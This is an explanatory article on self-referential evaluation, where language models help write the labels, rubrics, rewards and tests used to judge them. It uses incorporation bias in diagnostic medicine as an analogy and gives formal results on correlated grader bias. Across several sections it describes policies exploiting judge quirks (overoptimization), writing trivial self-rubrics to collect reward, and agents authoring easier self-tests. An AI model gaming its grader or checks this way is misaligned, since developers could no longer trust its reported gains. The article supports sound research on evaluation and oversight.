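# Self-referential evaluation: when models help produce the labels, rubrics and benchmarks they are judged by

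## What it means for a model to be judged by its own products

Self-referential evaluation measures a language model against material that the same model, or a similar one, helped to make. That material may be the example answers the model learned from, the score that guided its training, the criteria for a good answer, the test questions or the final grade. A rising score may then mean that the model has become better at its task, or only that it agrees more closely with a standard that reflects its own habits.

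### How developers train and grade a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a model that continues text fluently but answers questions unreliably, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect questions with good answers and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make such answers more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a person, a program or another model gives each one a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. A program can compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code by checking the result, but it usually cannot do this for medical advice or a summary, so people or a model must provide the score. The model whose answers are scored, in training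 or in a test, is called the policy.

Evaluation needs test items, a standard of correctness and a grader. The standard may be an answer key or a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria that developers often write separately for each question. The grader may be a program that compares strings, a person, or a judge, which is a model that scores, ranks or accepts answers. Some judges also receive a correct answer for comparison, but a reference-free judge receives only the question and the policy's answer. A generator is a model that writes training data, rubrics or test items.

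### One chatbot and five entry points

Suppose a company builds a chatbot to answer patients' questions about medicines. It needs several thousand example answers for training, and doctors are expensive, so the company uses a large general-purpose model to write them. When a patient with a sore knee asks how much ibuprofen to take, the model's answer gives a correct dose and recommends taking it with food. But it never includes a question about whether the patient is on a blood thinner such as warfarin, although combining the two drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. The chatbot learns this omission along with the rest of the answers.

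A smaller model from the same family then drafts a rubric for each question in the company's release test. The ibuprofen rubric gives one point each for the dose, the advice about food and telling the patient when to see a doctor. It gives none for asking about other medicines, because the drafting model has the same gap. A third model from the family gives the chatbot's answer full marks against this rubric. Suppose the chatbot scores 94 out of 100 overall, up from 71 before training. Much of that rise may be real, since the doses are right and the answers are clearer. But a pharmacist would still fail the ibuprofen answer, and no step in the pipeline could reveal that.

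The company used models in three places. There are two more, the reward and the test items.

| Entry point | What a model supplies | What happens when it shares an error with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | Example answers for the policy to imitate | The policy acquires or keeps the error |
| Reward | Scores for the policy's attempts during reinforcement learning | Training makes the error more frequent |
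| Criteria | Rubrics or other lists of what a good answer contains | The error costs no points |
| Test items | Questions, often with their answer keys | Questions that would expose the error are missing, or the key repeats it |
| Final grade | Verdicts on the finished policy's answers | The reported score counts wrong answers as right |

Errors in the labels or the reward change the chatbot, while errors in the test items or the final grade change only the measurement. Errors in a rubric can do either, depending on whether the company uses it for training or only for testing. This difference matters when deciding where to use scarce human effort. If a model had written all the training answers and a pharmacist had graded the release test, the chatbot would have had the same flaw, but the company might have found it.

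### Same model, related models, same mistakes

People often run together three situations that differ in how easy they are to notice.

In the simplest case, a model grades answers that it wrote itself. Models tend to score their own answers higher than their quality warrants, which researchers call self-preference bias.

A model may also be judged by a related model, and the relation can be indirect. *Preference Leakage* (2025), an experimental paper on judges that grade models trained on machine-written data, distinguishes three links between the model that generates the data and the judge. They may be the same model, one may have learned from the other's outputs ("inheritance"), or they may belong to one family, either in the same series or in different ones. In its tests, scores were inflated most when the generator and judge were the same model, and least when they came from different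 series of one family. A judge can thus favour another company's model merely because that model learned from text that the judge or a related model wrote.

Unrelated models can make the same mistakes too. Two companies may train their systems separately, exchange no outputs, and still have both systems give the same wrong answer about a drug because they were trained on the same web pages. No model card would disclose this. The only way to find it is to check both models' answers against a correct source, so using a grader from another company is rather weak evidence of independence. Models from the same family also need not fail together on every task, since a model can sometimes catch an error when reviewing text that it would have made when generating it. A family relationship is a reason to suspect that models' errors overlap, and that overlap distorts the score.

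An independent reference is a standard of correctness whose errors are unrelated to those of the model under evaluation. The usual examples are an expert's label and an executable test, such as running a program to check its output. An independent reference can still be wrong. A pharmacist makes mistakes, but has no particular tendency to make them where the chatbot does. Independence depends on how the reference was produced, so even a human label or an executable test can lack it. A pharmacist who corrects a label drafted by a model may leave the draft's omission in place, and if the model that wrote a program also wrote its tests, both may rest on the same misreading of the task.

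### Incorporation bias in diagnostic medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem. They measure a diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing it with a reference standard, the procedure that decides who has the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) points out that the calculation assumes the standard is always right. Every disagreement therefore counts against the test. If the test's own result helps decide who has the disease, some of those disagreements cannot occur. *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, 2013) shows that this effect, called incorporation bias, raises both sensitivity and specificity.

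A recent example is *Accuracy of plasma cell-free DNA PCR for non-invasive diagnosis of mucormycosis* (Mah, Lieu and colleagues, 2025), which assessed a blood test for a life-threatening mould infection. Of the 47 patients counted as proven or probable cases, 40 had tested positive, a sensitivity of 85.1%. But the study had widened the usual case definition so that two consecutive positive results on the blood test itself could serve as the laboratory evidence, and seven of the 47 patients qualified only that way. Those seven could not count as misses, because they would not have been counted as cases without their positive results. Without them, the test found 33 of 40 cases, or 82.5%.

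*Plasma cell-free DNA PCR for diagnosing mucormycosis* (Muthu, Sehgal and Agarwal, 2025), a letter replying to the study, called this incorporation bias. It compared a sensitivity of 92% among probable cases with 79% among proven ones, for whom the standard did not depend on the blood test. (The study's own accuracy table gives 28 of 34 proven cases, or 82.4%.) The comparison is shaky because there were only 13 probable cases, and doctors treated all seven disputed patients for the infection, so many of them may well have had it. The bias is real but changes the overall figure by less than three percentage points.

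The effect can be far larger when the test determines who counts as a case. *Real-life clinical sensitivity of SARS-CoV-2 RT-PCR test in symptomatic patients* (Kortela, Kirjavainen and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a patient's first laboratory test in Helsinki detected the coronavirus. Among people who tested positive at some point, the figure was 89.9%. It fell to 47.3% when the researchers added patients with strong clinical signs of COVID-19 who never tested positive. Some of the added patients presumably had another illness, which would make the second figure too low. But the first figure excludes any infected person whom the test missed every time. All but one of the studies in the systematic review *At what times during infection is SARS-CoV-2 detectable and no longer detectable* (2020) were also restricted to people with at least one positive test.

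Kohn and colleagues describe a case closer to the chatbot's. Two cardiologists had the chest X-rays in front of them when they decided which patients in a study had heart failure, and an enlarged heart on the X-ray turned out to be the best clinical predictor of heart failure. This result showed how much weight the cardiologists gave to heart size. A study built this way measures how well a finding predicts the diagnosis rather than the disease. Similarly, the chatbot's 94 measures how well its answers predict a related model's approval.

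A flawed standard can also lower a score. According to Kohn and colleagues, an imperfect standard raises the apparent accuracy of a medical test when the two tend to err on the same patients, and lowers it when their errors are independent. The same is true of graders. If a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, a grader that misjudges ten answers at random will report a score of about 82, while one that misjudges exactly the ten wrong answers will report 100. Both graders are 90% accurate, so a developer can't tell from a grader's accuracy alone whether the score is too high or too low.

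Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of head scans in children with a shunt, a tube that drains fluid from the brain. The study's standard for a blocked shunt was the surgeon's decision to operate, and surgeons had undoubtedly used the scans in deciding. This bias could only have made the scans look better, so the study's conclusion that they were rather poor still stood. The bias matters when the reported accuracy is excellent. By the same reasoning, a poor mark from a related judge deserves more trust than an excellent one.

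The medical analogy is too mild in one respect. Scoring a blood test doesn't change the test, but each round of reinforcement learning shifts the policy towards whatever the judge scores highly, even when the judge is wrong.

### Contamination and ordinary judge bias

Test-set contamination is the better-known cause of misleading benchmark scores. It occurs when test questions or their answers are in the training data, so the model can recall what it should have worked out. New or secret questions solve that problem, but they would not help with the medical chatbot, which could still receive full marks for a dangerous answer to an ibuprofen question that nobody had asked before.

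In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, a study of how researchers evaluate self-improving AI systems, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) distinguish the development signal from an audit. The development signal is the score that guides training or the choice of which changes to keep. An audit checks the claimed gain with a measurement that played no part in those decisions. It is independent only if nobody has used its tasks to select anything and its grader does not share the systematic errors of the judge used in development. A fresh benchmark meets the first condition but may fail the second if the same family of judges grades it. If the development judge and the audit grader both accept the same wrong answer, the audit cannot reveal the error. An audit can fail both conditions if a single generator writes the training data and the test.

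Judges also have biases that apply no matter who wrote the answers. Many rate the longer of two answers higher, or the one that comes first. Evaluators can reduce these biases by swapping the order or adjusting for length. But a general bias can still favor a judge's own family of models. If the family tends to write at length and its judges reward length, the family gains an advantage, and it would be hard to tell from the scores alone whether the judge responded to length or to something more particular in the family's style.

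### Why developers accept the risk

Developers use models as judges mostly because of cost and speed. Reinforcement learning on medical advice, for example, can require far more scores than any panel of doctors could supply, and it needs them while training is running. A model judge takes its criteria in plain language, so a developer can move it from medical advice to legal summaries by rewriting the instructions. Many tasks that people want from a chatbot also have no answer key, so developers have to choose between a model's judgments and a small number of expensive human ones.

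Using a standard that isn't independent can also be defended on grounds of quality, as it has been in medicine. Worster and Carpenter thought the surgeon's decision a reasonable standard in the shunt study because no other generally accepted one existed. The trial protocol *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn’s disease)* (2014) describes a similar problem for an expert panel that had to decide which patients had Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, in a study of two kinds of scan. If the panel sees the scans, they may appear more accurate than they are, but if it doesn't, it may get the diagnosis wrong. A developer who bars every capable model from grading may similarly end up with a standard that is independent but worse. The trial's planners considered having the panel decide first without the scans and again after seeing them, but rejected this because it would have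 taken too much time and too many people for a study of that size.

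## Published training recipes: where models supply the labels, rewards and rubrics

Developers were already using models for part of the grading in 2022. The recipes they have published since then differ in which model writes the answers, which one scores them and which one is trained. These differences determine whether anything outside the training loop can still correct a mistake.

### One model that answers and scores

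In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced human labels for harmful content with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, a model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer using a principle and rewrites it. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to give the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes pairs of answers, and a model chooses the one in each pair that fits a principle better. Those choices train a preference model, which gives each answer a single score, and reinforcement learning uses that score as the reward. People still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, place the work among the early efforts to replace tacit notions of quality with explicit ones.

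Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, did not use a separate preference model. Training starts from a small set of human-written examples. The model then writes several answers to a question and scores each one using a fixed instruction. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form a pair, and training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. The updated model writes and scores the answers in the next round. If the model gave an answer about ibuprofen no credit for asking about warfarin, the resulting pair could teach it not to ask. In a later scheme, meta-rewarding, the model also judges its own judgments, according to the review of the field in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026).

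*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a similar arrangement at a much larger scale. For requests without a checkable answer, the model compares its own answers in pairs against a set of rubrics, and the results supply the reward. Moonshot's staff wrote some of the rubrics. The company also kept training the model as a critic on tasks with checkable answers, to improve its more subjective judgments.

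*AudioRSI* (2026), a recent recipe for models that reason about sound, mixes the two kinds of reward directly. A copy of the policy's weights acts as critic and compares each chain of reasoning with every other chain sampled for the same question. The average result is the chain's self-critique reward, and the total is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha \, R_{\text{self-critique}}$$

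where the outcome term depends on whether the answer is correct and α sets the weight of the model's own opinion. When every sampled chain reaches the right answer, the outcome term is the same for all of them, and the model's own opinion alone decides which chain training favours. The same happens when every chain is wrong. The independent reference therefore has no influence on the questions that the policy always gets wrong, although these are the ones where outside correction would help most.

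### Rubrics as the reward

An overall score gives no reasons, and a weak judge may struggle to produce an accurate one. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) have a large model write a rubric for each training question, guided by a reference answer. During training, a judge scores the policy's answers against the rubric, and the score is the reward. Only the policy's weights change. The judge can check the criteria one by one or, with fewer calls, use the whole rubric to give a single score.

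Most of the recent recipes turn such scores into updates with a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy writes a group of answers to one question, often eight. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), which trains both a policy and a rubric writer this way, gives the rule for comparing them as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}$$

r<sub>i</sub> is the reward for answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

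The update depends only on score differences within the group. If a judge gives all eight answers the same undeserved credit, the mean rises by the same amount and the update is unchanged. Such an error would make test scores misleading, but it wouldn't harm training. Training suffers when only some of the answers get undeserved credit.

In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the policy writes its own rubric before it answers. Part of the reward depends on whether the answer satisfies this rubric, and the paper notes that the policy could earn that part by writing a few trivial criteria. Another part depends on a "golden" rubric from a dataset called OpenRubrics. The golden rubric comes from outside the policy, but a model wrote it, so it is a weaker check than its name suggests. According to *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated rubric writing, the OpenRubrics method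 prompts a model to derive criteria from answers that already have a preference order.

### Training the rubric writer as well

A fixed rubric writer never improves, so several groups now train the writer too. *EVOLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) uses one model, Qwen3-8B, with about eight billion parameters, both to answer questions and to write rubrics, with a different prompt for each role. The judge is a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, whose weights never change. Training switches between the roles every 50 steps. In the policy phase, the model writes one rubric and eight answers for each question, and the judge's scores are the reward for the answers. In the rubric phase, the model writes several rubrics for one question, and each rubric is rewarded for helping the judge tell a better answer from a worse one.

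*Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, an abstract on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR, states this reward in its simplest form:

$$R(r) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } J(q, r, a^{+}) > J(q, r, a^{-}) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The judge's score J depends on the question q, the rubric r and the answer. Under a binary reward, the rubric earns 1 if it leads the judge to score a<sup>+</sup>, the answer labelled better, above a<sup>−</sup>, the answer labelled worse. EVOLM's main version rewards the rubric with 0.7 times the difference between the two scores, plus 0.3 if the judge can read the rubric's format. Without this format bonus, the share of readable rubrics fell to 67% by the end of training, or to 23% with the binary reward.

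The ICLR abstract is probably an earlier version of EVOLM, so counting the two as separate confirmations would be a mistake. Their titles are nearly the same, and both report an average of 66.7 for a policy trained with rubrics from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The abstract's main result, 69.5, also matches the figure Li and colleagues give for the binary reward when they compare reward designs.

The binary reward requires a label for which answer is better, and no person provides it. Li and colleagues build the pairs from the policy's own output in three ways. In "temporal contrast", an answer from the current policy counts as better than one the policy wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. In the "inferred question" method, the policy reads an answer, guesses the question and answers its guess, and this new answer counts as worse than the original. In the third method, the policy writes one answer with a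 rubric in its prompt and one without, and the answer written with the rubric counts as better. All three methods label answers by how they were produced, without anyone comparing the answers themselves.

The main result comes from temporal contrast, whose labels Li and colleagues justify by arguing that the policy improves over training. The labels therefore depend on the very improvement that the training is supposed to produce.

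### One question through the loop

Li and colleagues print the rubrics their model wrote for a simple problem asking for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. The final version gives 0.80 for deriving the answer 144 from the perimeter, 0.15 for using the perimeter and area formulas correctly, and 0.05 for giving a logical explanation.

Suppose an earlier version of the policy answered 128, from a rectangle of 16 by 8, and the current one answers 144, from a square with sides of 12. The judge gives the current answer 1.00. The earlier answer loses the 0.80 for the result and scores 0.20. This order agrees with the label, so the binary reward is 1, and EVOLM's main formula gives 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 = 0.86. A vaguer rubric might have only the criterion "correctly calculates the maximum area". A small judge that can't solve the problem might give both answers full marks,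 and the tie would make the rubric's binary reward 0.

If five of eight sampled rubrics rank the pair correctly, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. The five successful rubrics get an advantage of about +0.77 and the other three get about −1.29. The update therefore increases the share of rubrics that name 144. In the next policy phase, one of these rubrics scores eight new answers to the problem. If six give 144 and score 1.00, and two give 128 and score 0.20, the policy becomes more likely to answer 144.

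If the two answers are reversed, so that the earlier policy said 144 and the current one says 128, the label still marks the current answer as better. A rubric that names 144 then earns 0, and one that names 128 earns 1. The rubric phase would teach the rubric writer a wrong answer key, and the policy phase would reward answers that match it. A few such reversals among many thousands of pairs probably do little damage, provided that later answers are usually better. A steady trend is more dangerous. If answers grow longer or more confident during training, a rubric that rewards length or confidence will rank the pairs as the labels do, whether or not either trait makes the answers more helpful.

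The loop also has trouble with mistakes that never change. Suppose the early and late answers about ibuprofen both fail to ask about other medicines. A criterion that requires the question gives both answers zero, so it can't help the judge separate them. In EVOLM, it also narrows the gap between their scores, because the weights in a rubric have to add up to about one. If the new criterion takes a weight of 0.3, only 0.7 remains for the criteria on which the answers differ, and a gap of 1.0 shrinks to 0.7. EVOLM's main reward for the rubric shrinks too, which discourages the criterion that would expose the shared omission.

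Over training, the share of criteria that name a specific expected value rose from 6.9% in the untrained model's rubrics to 19.3%. Li and colleagues describe this as a strategy that the rubric writer discovers, because a small judge can check for a number more reliably than it can check a proof. The strategy also comes partly from the prompt, which tells the model to name the expected answer in a heavily weighted criterion when a question has a short, verifiable one. The number 144 was in the rubric after only 100 steps. The rubric has become an answer key, and the same model writes both the key and the answers. If the model consistently gets a problem wrong, its key will probably contain the same wrong number.

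### How much EVOLM gained, and on whose tests

The policy that EVOLM trained averaged 69.3 on twelve public benchmarks, compared with 66.7 when the rubrics came from GPT-4.1. Rubrics from Qwen3-8B before any rubric training gave 67.5, which is the more informative comparison because it shows that training the rubric writer added 1.8 points.

Neither the rubric writer nor the judge graded these benchmarks. Most have answer keys, and the two coding benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, are scored by running the model's programs. The EVOLM policy scored 86.2 on HumanEval+ and 68.5 on MBPP+, while the policy trained on the untrained model's rubrics scored 73.7 and 58.4. On the other ten benchmarks, the EVOLM policy scored 0.2 points lower on average. It scored 3.7 points lower on AlpacaEval, where a model grades open-ended answers. If training had mainly taught the policy to score well with model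 judges, one would expect gains on AlpacaEval rather than on coding. The coding gain looks real, but there is little sign of a gain elsewhere.

The method may not account for the whole difference. Replacing the judge with a somewhat larger one, Qwen3-4B, lowered the average to 66.5, below the figure for untrained rubrics with the small judge. Switching roles every two steps instead of every 50 gave 67.9. Differences of one or two points are thus about as large as the effect of changing ordinary settings. The main configuration also uses the best option that Li and colleagues tried for the switching interval, the type of pair, the age of the earlier answers and the size of the judge, all measured on the twelve benchmarks that supply the headline figure. If these comparisons guided the choice of configuration, the benchmarks are still independent references but no longer a clean test of the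 method.

Li and colleagues also tested whether using one model in both roles does harm. The rubrics scored 48.4% on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge picks the preferred answer, when two separate copies of Qwen3-8B filled the roles, and 46.0% when one model filled both. They read this as a mild self-evaluation bias, in which the model writes criteria that its own answers naturally satisfy. However, the policies scored 69.3 in both setups. The 2.4-point gap is also weak evidence, since changing the switching interval alone moved the same score between 44.5% and 48.5%.

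### Agreement and model strength as stand-ins for a label

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, avoid the assumption that later answers are better. They train only the rubric writer and leave the policy out. The writer first learns from about 207,000 questions with rubrics, drawn from an existing collection and from the authors' own synthetic additions. It then writes eight rubrics for each new question. A fixed model writes one answer to fit each rubric and scores every answer against every rubric. The main reward for rubric i is

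$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

where m is the number of usable rubrics, s<sub>ij</sub> is the score that rubric j gives to the answer written for rubric i, and P<sub>j</sub> is the highest score possible under rubric j. A narrow rubric should lead to a narrow answer, which does badly under the other seven. Smaller terms favour rubrics that spread the answers apart and penalise criteria that duplicate one another.

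Chen and colleagues compare this to a majority vote, where agreement among noisy judgments can reveal what they have in common. Voting corrects errors best when the errors are independent, but those in eight samples from one model are not. A requirement that appears in only one of the eight rubrics affects an eighth of each answer's total score, and a requirement missing from all of them has no effect.

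Chen and colleagues tested the trained rubric writer on 700 questions that already had expert-written rubrics. They ranked eight models' answers under the expert rubrics and the generated ones, using a Qwen model to apply both. For the middle-sized rubric writer, training raised the correlation between the two rankings from 0.324 to 0.452, and training with the agreement reward alone raised it to 0.438. This closer match with expert rubrics does not show that training a policy on the generated rubrics would improve it.

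Tkachenko and colleagues train a policy but not their rubric writer, Rubricon, which is a sequence of prompts for an existing model. It drafts five rubrics, keeps the most promising one, adds criteria for requirements and flaws that the draft missed, and removes criteria that look misleading. The main measure of a criterion is its "strong–weak edge", the share of a stronger model's answers that satisfy it minus the share of a weaker model's answers that do. In the comparison with expert rubrics, the stronger model was GPT-5.1, which also wrote Rubricon's rubrics, and the weaker was Llama-3.1-8B.

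The stronger model's general advantage in quality is thus treated as an advantage on every criterion. Suppose that none of the stronger model's five answers about ibuprofen contains a question about other medicines, but one of the weaker model's three does. The criterion's edge is 0 − 0.33 = −0.33. Rubricon deletes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, so it would remove the one that the pharmacist cares about most. Although the label here comes from a separate comparison model, the result is much the same as in EVOLM, in that the rubric ends up without a criterion that the model supplying the labels would fail.

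The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Training with Rubricon's rubrics raised the model's score on 500 held-out questions by 20.5%. Its final score was 4.5% higher than with rubrics from the best competing automatic method, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Qwen never trained on the physicians' criteria, so they are a good test of the rubrics. But Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite graded the answers in both training and the test, and Qwen could have learned to exploit its quirks. Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5 regrade the final answers, and the lead over the competing method persisted. Gemini's quirks therefore can't explain the lead, though all three graders might still accept some of the same bad answers.

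### The case for letting models supply the criteria

Cost is again the plainest argument. Tkachenko and colleagues point out that datasets with expert rubrics can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. Chen and colleagues add that criteria learned from human preferences cover only the ways in which the compared answers happened to differ. *EvoRubric* (2026), in which the policy generates criteria alongside its answers, argues that static human rubrics fall behind as the policy changes.

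Li and colleagues go further and argue that every outside source of reward limits how capable a model can become, because people cannot supervise abilities beyond their own and automatic checks exist only where there is a known answer. In their view, a model already learns a good deal about quality in pre-training, the training loop makes that knowledge usable, and criteria that change with the policy would remove the limit.

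Li and colleagues' best evidence against fixed standards comes from Skywork-RM-V2, a reward model that gives a single score without stated criteria. It reached 86.4% on RewardBench 2, compared with 46.0% for EVOLM's rubrics with the small judge, yet the policy trained on its scores averaged only 59.7 on the twelve benchmarks. Li and colleagues see this as overoptimization, in which a policy learns to exploit the flaws of its reward. The result is a good reason not to choose a training judge by its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. It is much weaker evidence that criteria have to evolve, because the untrained Qwen3-8B rubric writer was also fixed, and the policy trained on its rubrics scored 67.5.

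The ceiling argument also assumes that writing a good answer and recognising one are the same ability. But people can often check a program or proof that they could not have written, and a detailed rubric makes checking easier. Self-supplied criteria have a limit too, because comparing answers cannot reveal a mistake that all of them share. None of the reported gains shows whether a model can exceed the human limit, because they come from school mathematics, short programs, medical questions and other tasks for which people had already written the answers, tests or criteria. The gains support the narrower claim that model-written criteria can replace some human labels. Experiments would need to measure both true accuracy and reward to show whether accuracy keeps up over a long training run.

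In such papers, "without human annotation" describes only the loop, not the finished model. EVOLM started from a model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, and Rubricon's prompts for HealthBench included example answers written by experts. Tkachenko and colleagues, the more cautious of the two groups, write that existing models cannot properly judge their own rubrics and recommend that experts always review the results.

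### The recipes side by side

The last column lists what enters from outside after the starting model is in place.

| Recipe | Who labels or scores the answers | Who writes the criteria | Who or what supplies the final test | Outside signal in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI (2022) | A model for harmlessness, people for helpfulness | Anthropic's researchers | People choosing between models' answers | Written principles and human labels for helpfulness |
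| Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) | The policy | The researchers, in a fixed scoring instruction | Mainly another model, GPT-4 | Human-written examples at the start |
| Rubrics as Rewards (2025) | A separate judge | A large model | Physicians' criteria and answer keys | Reference answers for the rubric writer |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | The policy in the role of critic | Partly Moonshot's staff | Public benchmarks, many with answer keys or executable tests | Human-written rubrics and tasks with checkable answers |
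| EVOLM (2026) | A small frozen judge; the age or origin of an answer supplies the pair label | The policy | Twelve public benchmarks, mostly with answer keys or executable tests | Only the training questions |
| GenRubric (2026) | A fixed model | A rubric writer trained on agreement among its own rubrics | Experts' rubrics, applied by a Qwen model | Only the questions, once reinforcement learning begins |
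| Rubricon (2026) | A separate judge | An existing model, through prompts | Physicians' criteria, applied by the training judge and rechecked with two others | Experts' example answers and the choice of a stronger and a weaker model |

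## Formal results on graders that share errors

Developers report gains for these recipes as differences between two scores. Part of that difference can arise without any improvement, and a few short proofs show how large that part can be and when an evaluator could detect it.

### Keeping the best of many noisy scores

A score can rise even if the judge has no bias. Chen and colleagues' study of self-improving systems considers a loop that scores a starting system, tries N changes in turn, and keeps a change whenever its score beats the best so far. In their "null loop", none of the changes affects true performance. Every score is the same true value plus a random error, and the errors are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

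The first change beats the starting system half the time. The loop accepts the second change only if its score is the highest of three, and the chance of that is 1/3 because each of the three is equally likely to come out on top. In general the loop accepts change number i with probability 1/(i + 1), so the expected number of accepted changes is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{3}+\dots+\frac{1}{N+1}=\sum_{i=2}^{N+1}\frac{1}{i}$$

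On average, about 2.9 of 25 useless changes are accepted, and only about 6.5 of 1,000. Each acceptance raises the reported score. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average reported gain after N useless changes is σ times the expected maximum of N + 1 standard normal draws. That maximum is about 2.0 for 25 changes and 2.5 for 99. A system that answers 70% of questions correctly has a standard error of about 1.4 points on a test of 1,000 questions, so 25 useless changes would produce an average reported gain of nearly 3 points. An audit whose errors average zero for every system would find no gain on average.

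Independent errors are an extreme assumption. Successive versions of a system usually answer the same development questions, so luck with the questions affects all their scores. The count stays at 2.9, because its derivation assumes only symmetry between the scores, but the gain shrinks. For normal errors with the same correlation c between every pair, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − c), so a correlation of 0.75 would halve the 3 points. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the loop accepts nothing.

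Symmetry fails when the loop designs later changes using earlier results on the same questions. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, handle this case with a procedure called REUSE. The part of the system that proposes changes learns only whether each one was accepted, and the procedure divides its allowance for error among all the histories of decisions that could have occurred. With probability at least 1 − α, every accepted change is then a genuine improvement. The smallest improvement that the procedure can reliably detect is about

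$$\Delta_{\min}=\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of test questions, d is the share of questions on which the old and new systems have different outcomes, and δ is the part of α available for the comparison. Take 2,000 questions, eight candidates a round, α = 5% and d = 10%. In the first round an improvement has to be about 2.7 points, and by round 100, after five acceptances, about 6.9.

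The guarantee holds only if the questions are a fresh sample of the relevant tasks and no detailed results leak back into the search. It also covers only the score, so if a biased judge supplies the score, REUSE certifies an improvement in the judge's ratings that may not reflect better performance.

### An audit that shares part of the judge's bias

New questions don't help against a bias that the audit grader has too. Chen and colleagues write the development score r and the audit score a of a system s as

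$$r(s)=u(s)+b(s)+\varepsilon(s), \qquad a(s)=u(s)+\lambda\, b(s)+\xi(s)$$

Here u is true quality, b is the development judge's systematic bias towards that system's answers, and ε and ξ are what remains of the two errors. The number λ measures how much of the bias the audit grader carries. It is 0 for a grader with unrelated errors and 1 for the same judge used in the same way. Subtract the starting system's audit score from the final system's and take averages. If ξ averages zero for every system that the loop could select, the result is

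$$\text{audited gain}=\text{true gain}+\lambda\times\text{rise in } b$$

Suppose training improves the chatbot's answers by 1 point and also makes their tone more confident, which raises b by 6. The development score rises by 7, and the score from an audit grader with λ = 0.5 rises by 4. Three of those 4 points come from the tone, but a developer would probably be reassured, because the audit used new questions and a different grader and still showed more than half of the development gain.

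The two observed figures, 7 and 4, don't determine this, because they give only two equations for three unknowns. They fit a true gain of 4 with a rise of 3 in b and λ = 0, but also a true loss of 2 with a rise of 9 in b and λ = 2/3. Using another model as grader adds a third equation but also a fourth unknown, that model's own λ. Even if the development gain and the audited gain agree exactly, the reason could be either that bias didn't rise or that λ = 1.

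A reference whose errors are unrelated to b can determine both the change in b and λ. If an executable check or a panel of pharmacists measures the true gain as 1, then b rose by 6 and λ is 3/6. This value of λ applies to one grader in one use, because the same model may share less of the bias under another prompt.

The identity also assumes a single bias. A judge may favour both length and confidence, while an audit grader may share only the bias toward length. The effective λ then depends on which bias the policy is exploiting, so a value measured early in training could be wrong later. The scores must also be on a common scale, because two graders may rank every system in the same order and still disagree about whether a gain is worth 2 points or 10.

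### When the loop changes its own criterion

EVOLM and similar recipes train the rubric writer along with the policy, so the bias b changes between rounds. If b<sub>t</sub> is the judge's bias in round t, the score of an unchanged system s can rise by b<sub>T</sub>(s) − b<sub>0</sub>(s) between round 0 and round T.

Suppose the chatbot scores 60 under the first rubric. The rubric writer then drops some criteria that the chatbot fails, including the one about other medicines, and the same answers score 72. After more training the chatbot scores 74. The published curve would run from 60 to 74, although only 2 of the 14 points come from a change in the answers. Rescoring the old answers with the new rubric would reveal that the other 12 points come from the rubric change, but it wouldn't show which rubric is better. To find that out, developers need to check each new judge against a fixed outside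 reference before using it in the loop. Chen and colleagues note that this check makes the judges comparable from round to round, but doesn't make the outputs they grade comparable.

Drift does less harm within a single GRPO update, since all eight answers in a group are scored with the same rubric. It mainly makes scores from different times hard to compare. The same problem affects software agents that write their own tests, because a rising pass rate may only mean that the tests became easier. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) introduces the term "verifier–deployment gap" for the divergence between an agent's results on its own tests and its results on an evaluation hidden from it.

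### The gap between accepted and correct answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, an exact formula replaces the general bias term. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, starts from the policy's accuracy A and the judge's two error rates. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accepted share p and the judge–truth gap are

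$$p=A(1-\text{FNR})+(1-A)\,\text{FPR}$$

$$p-A=(1-A)\,\text{FPR}-A\cdot\text{FNR}\;\le\;1-A$$

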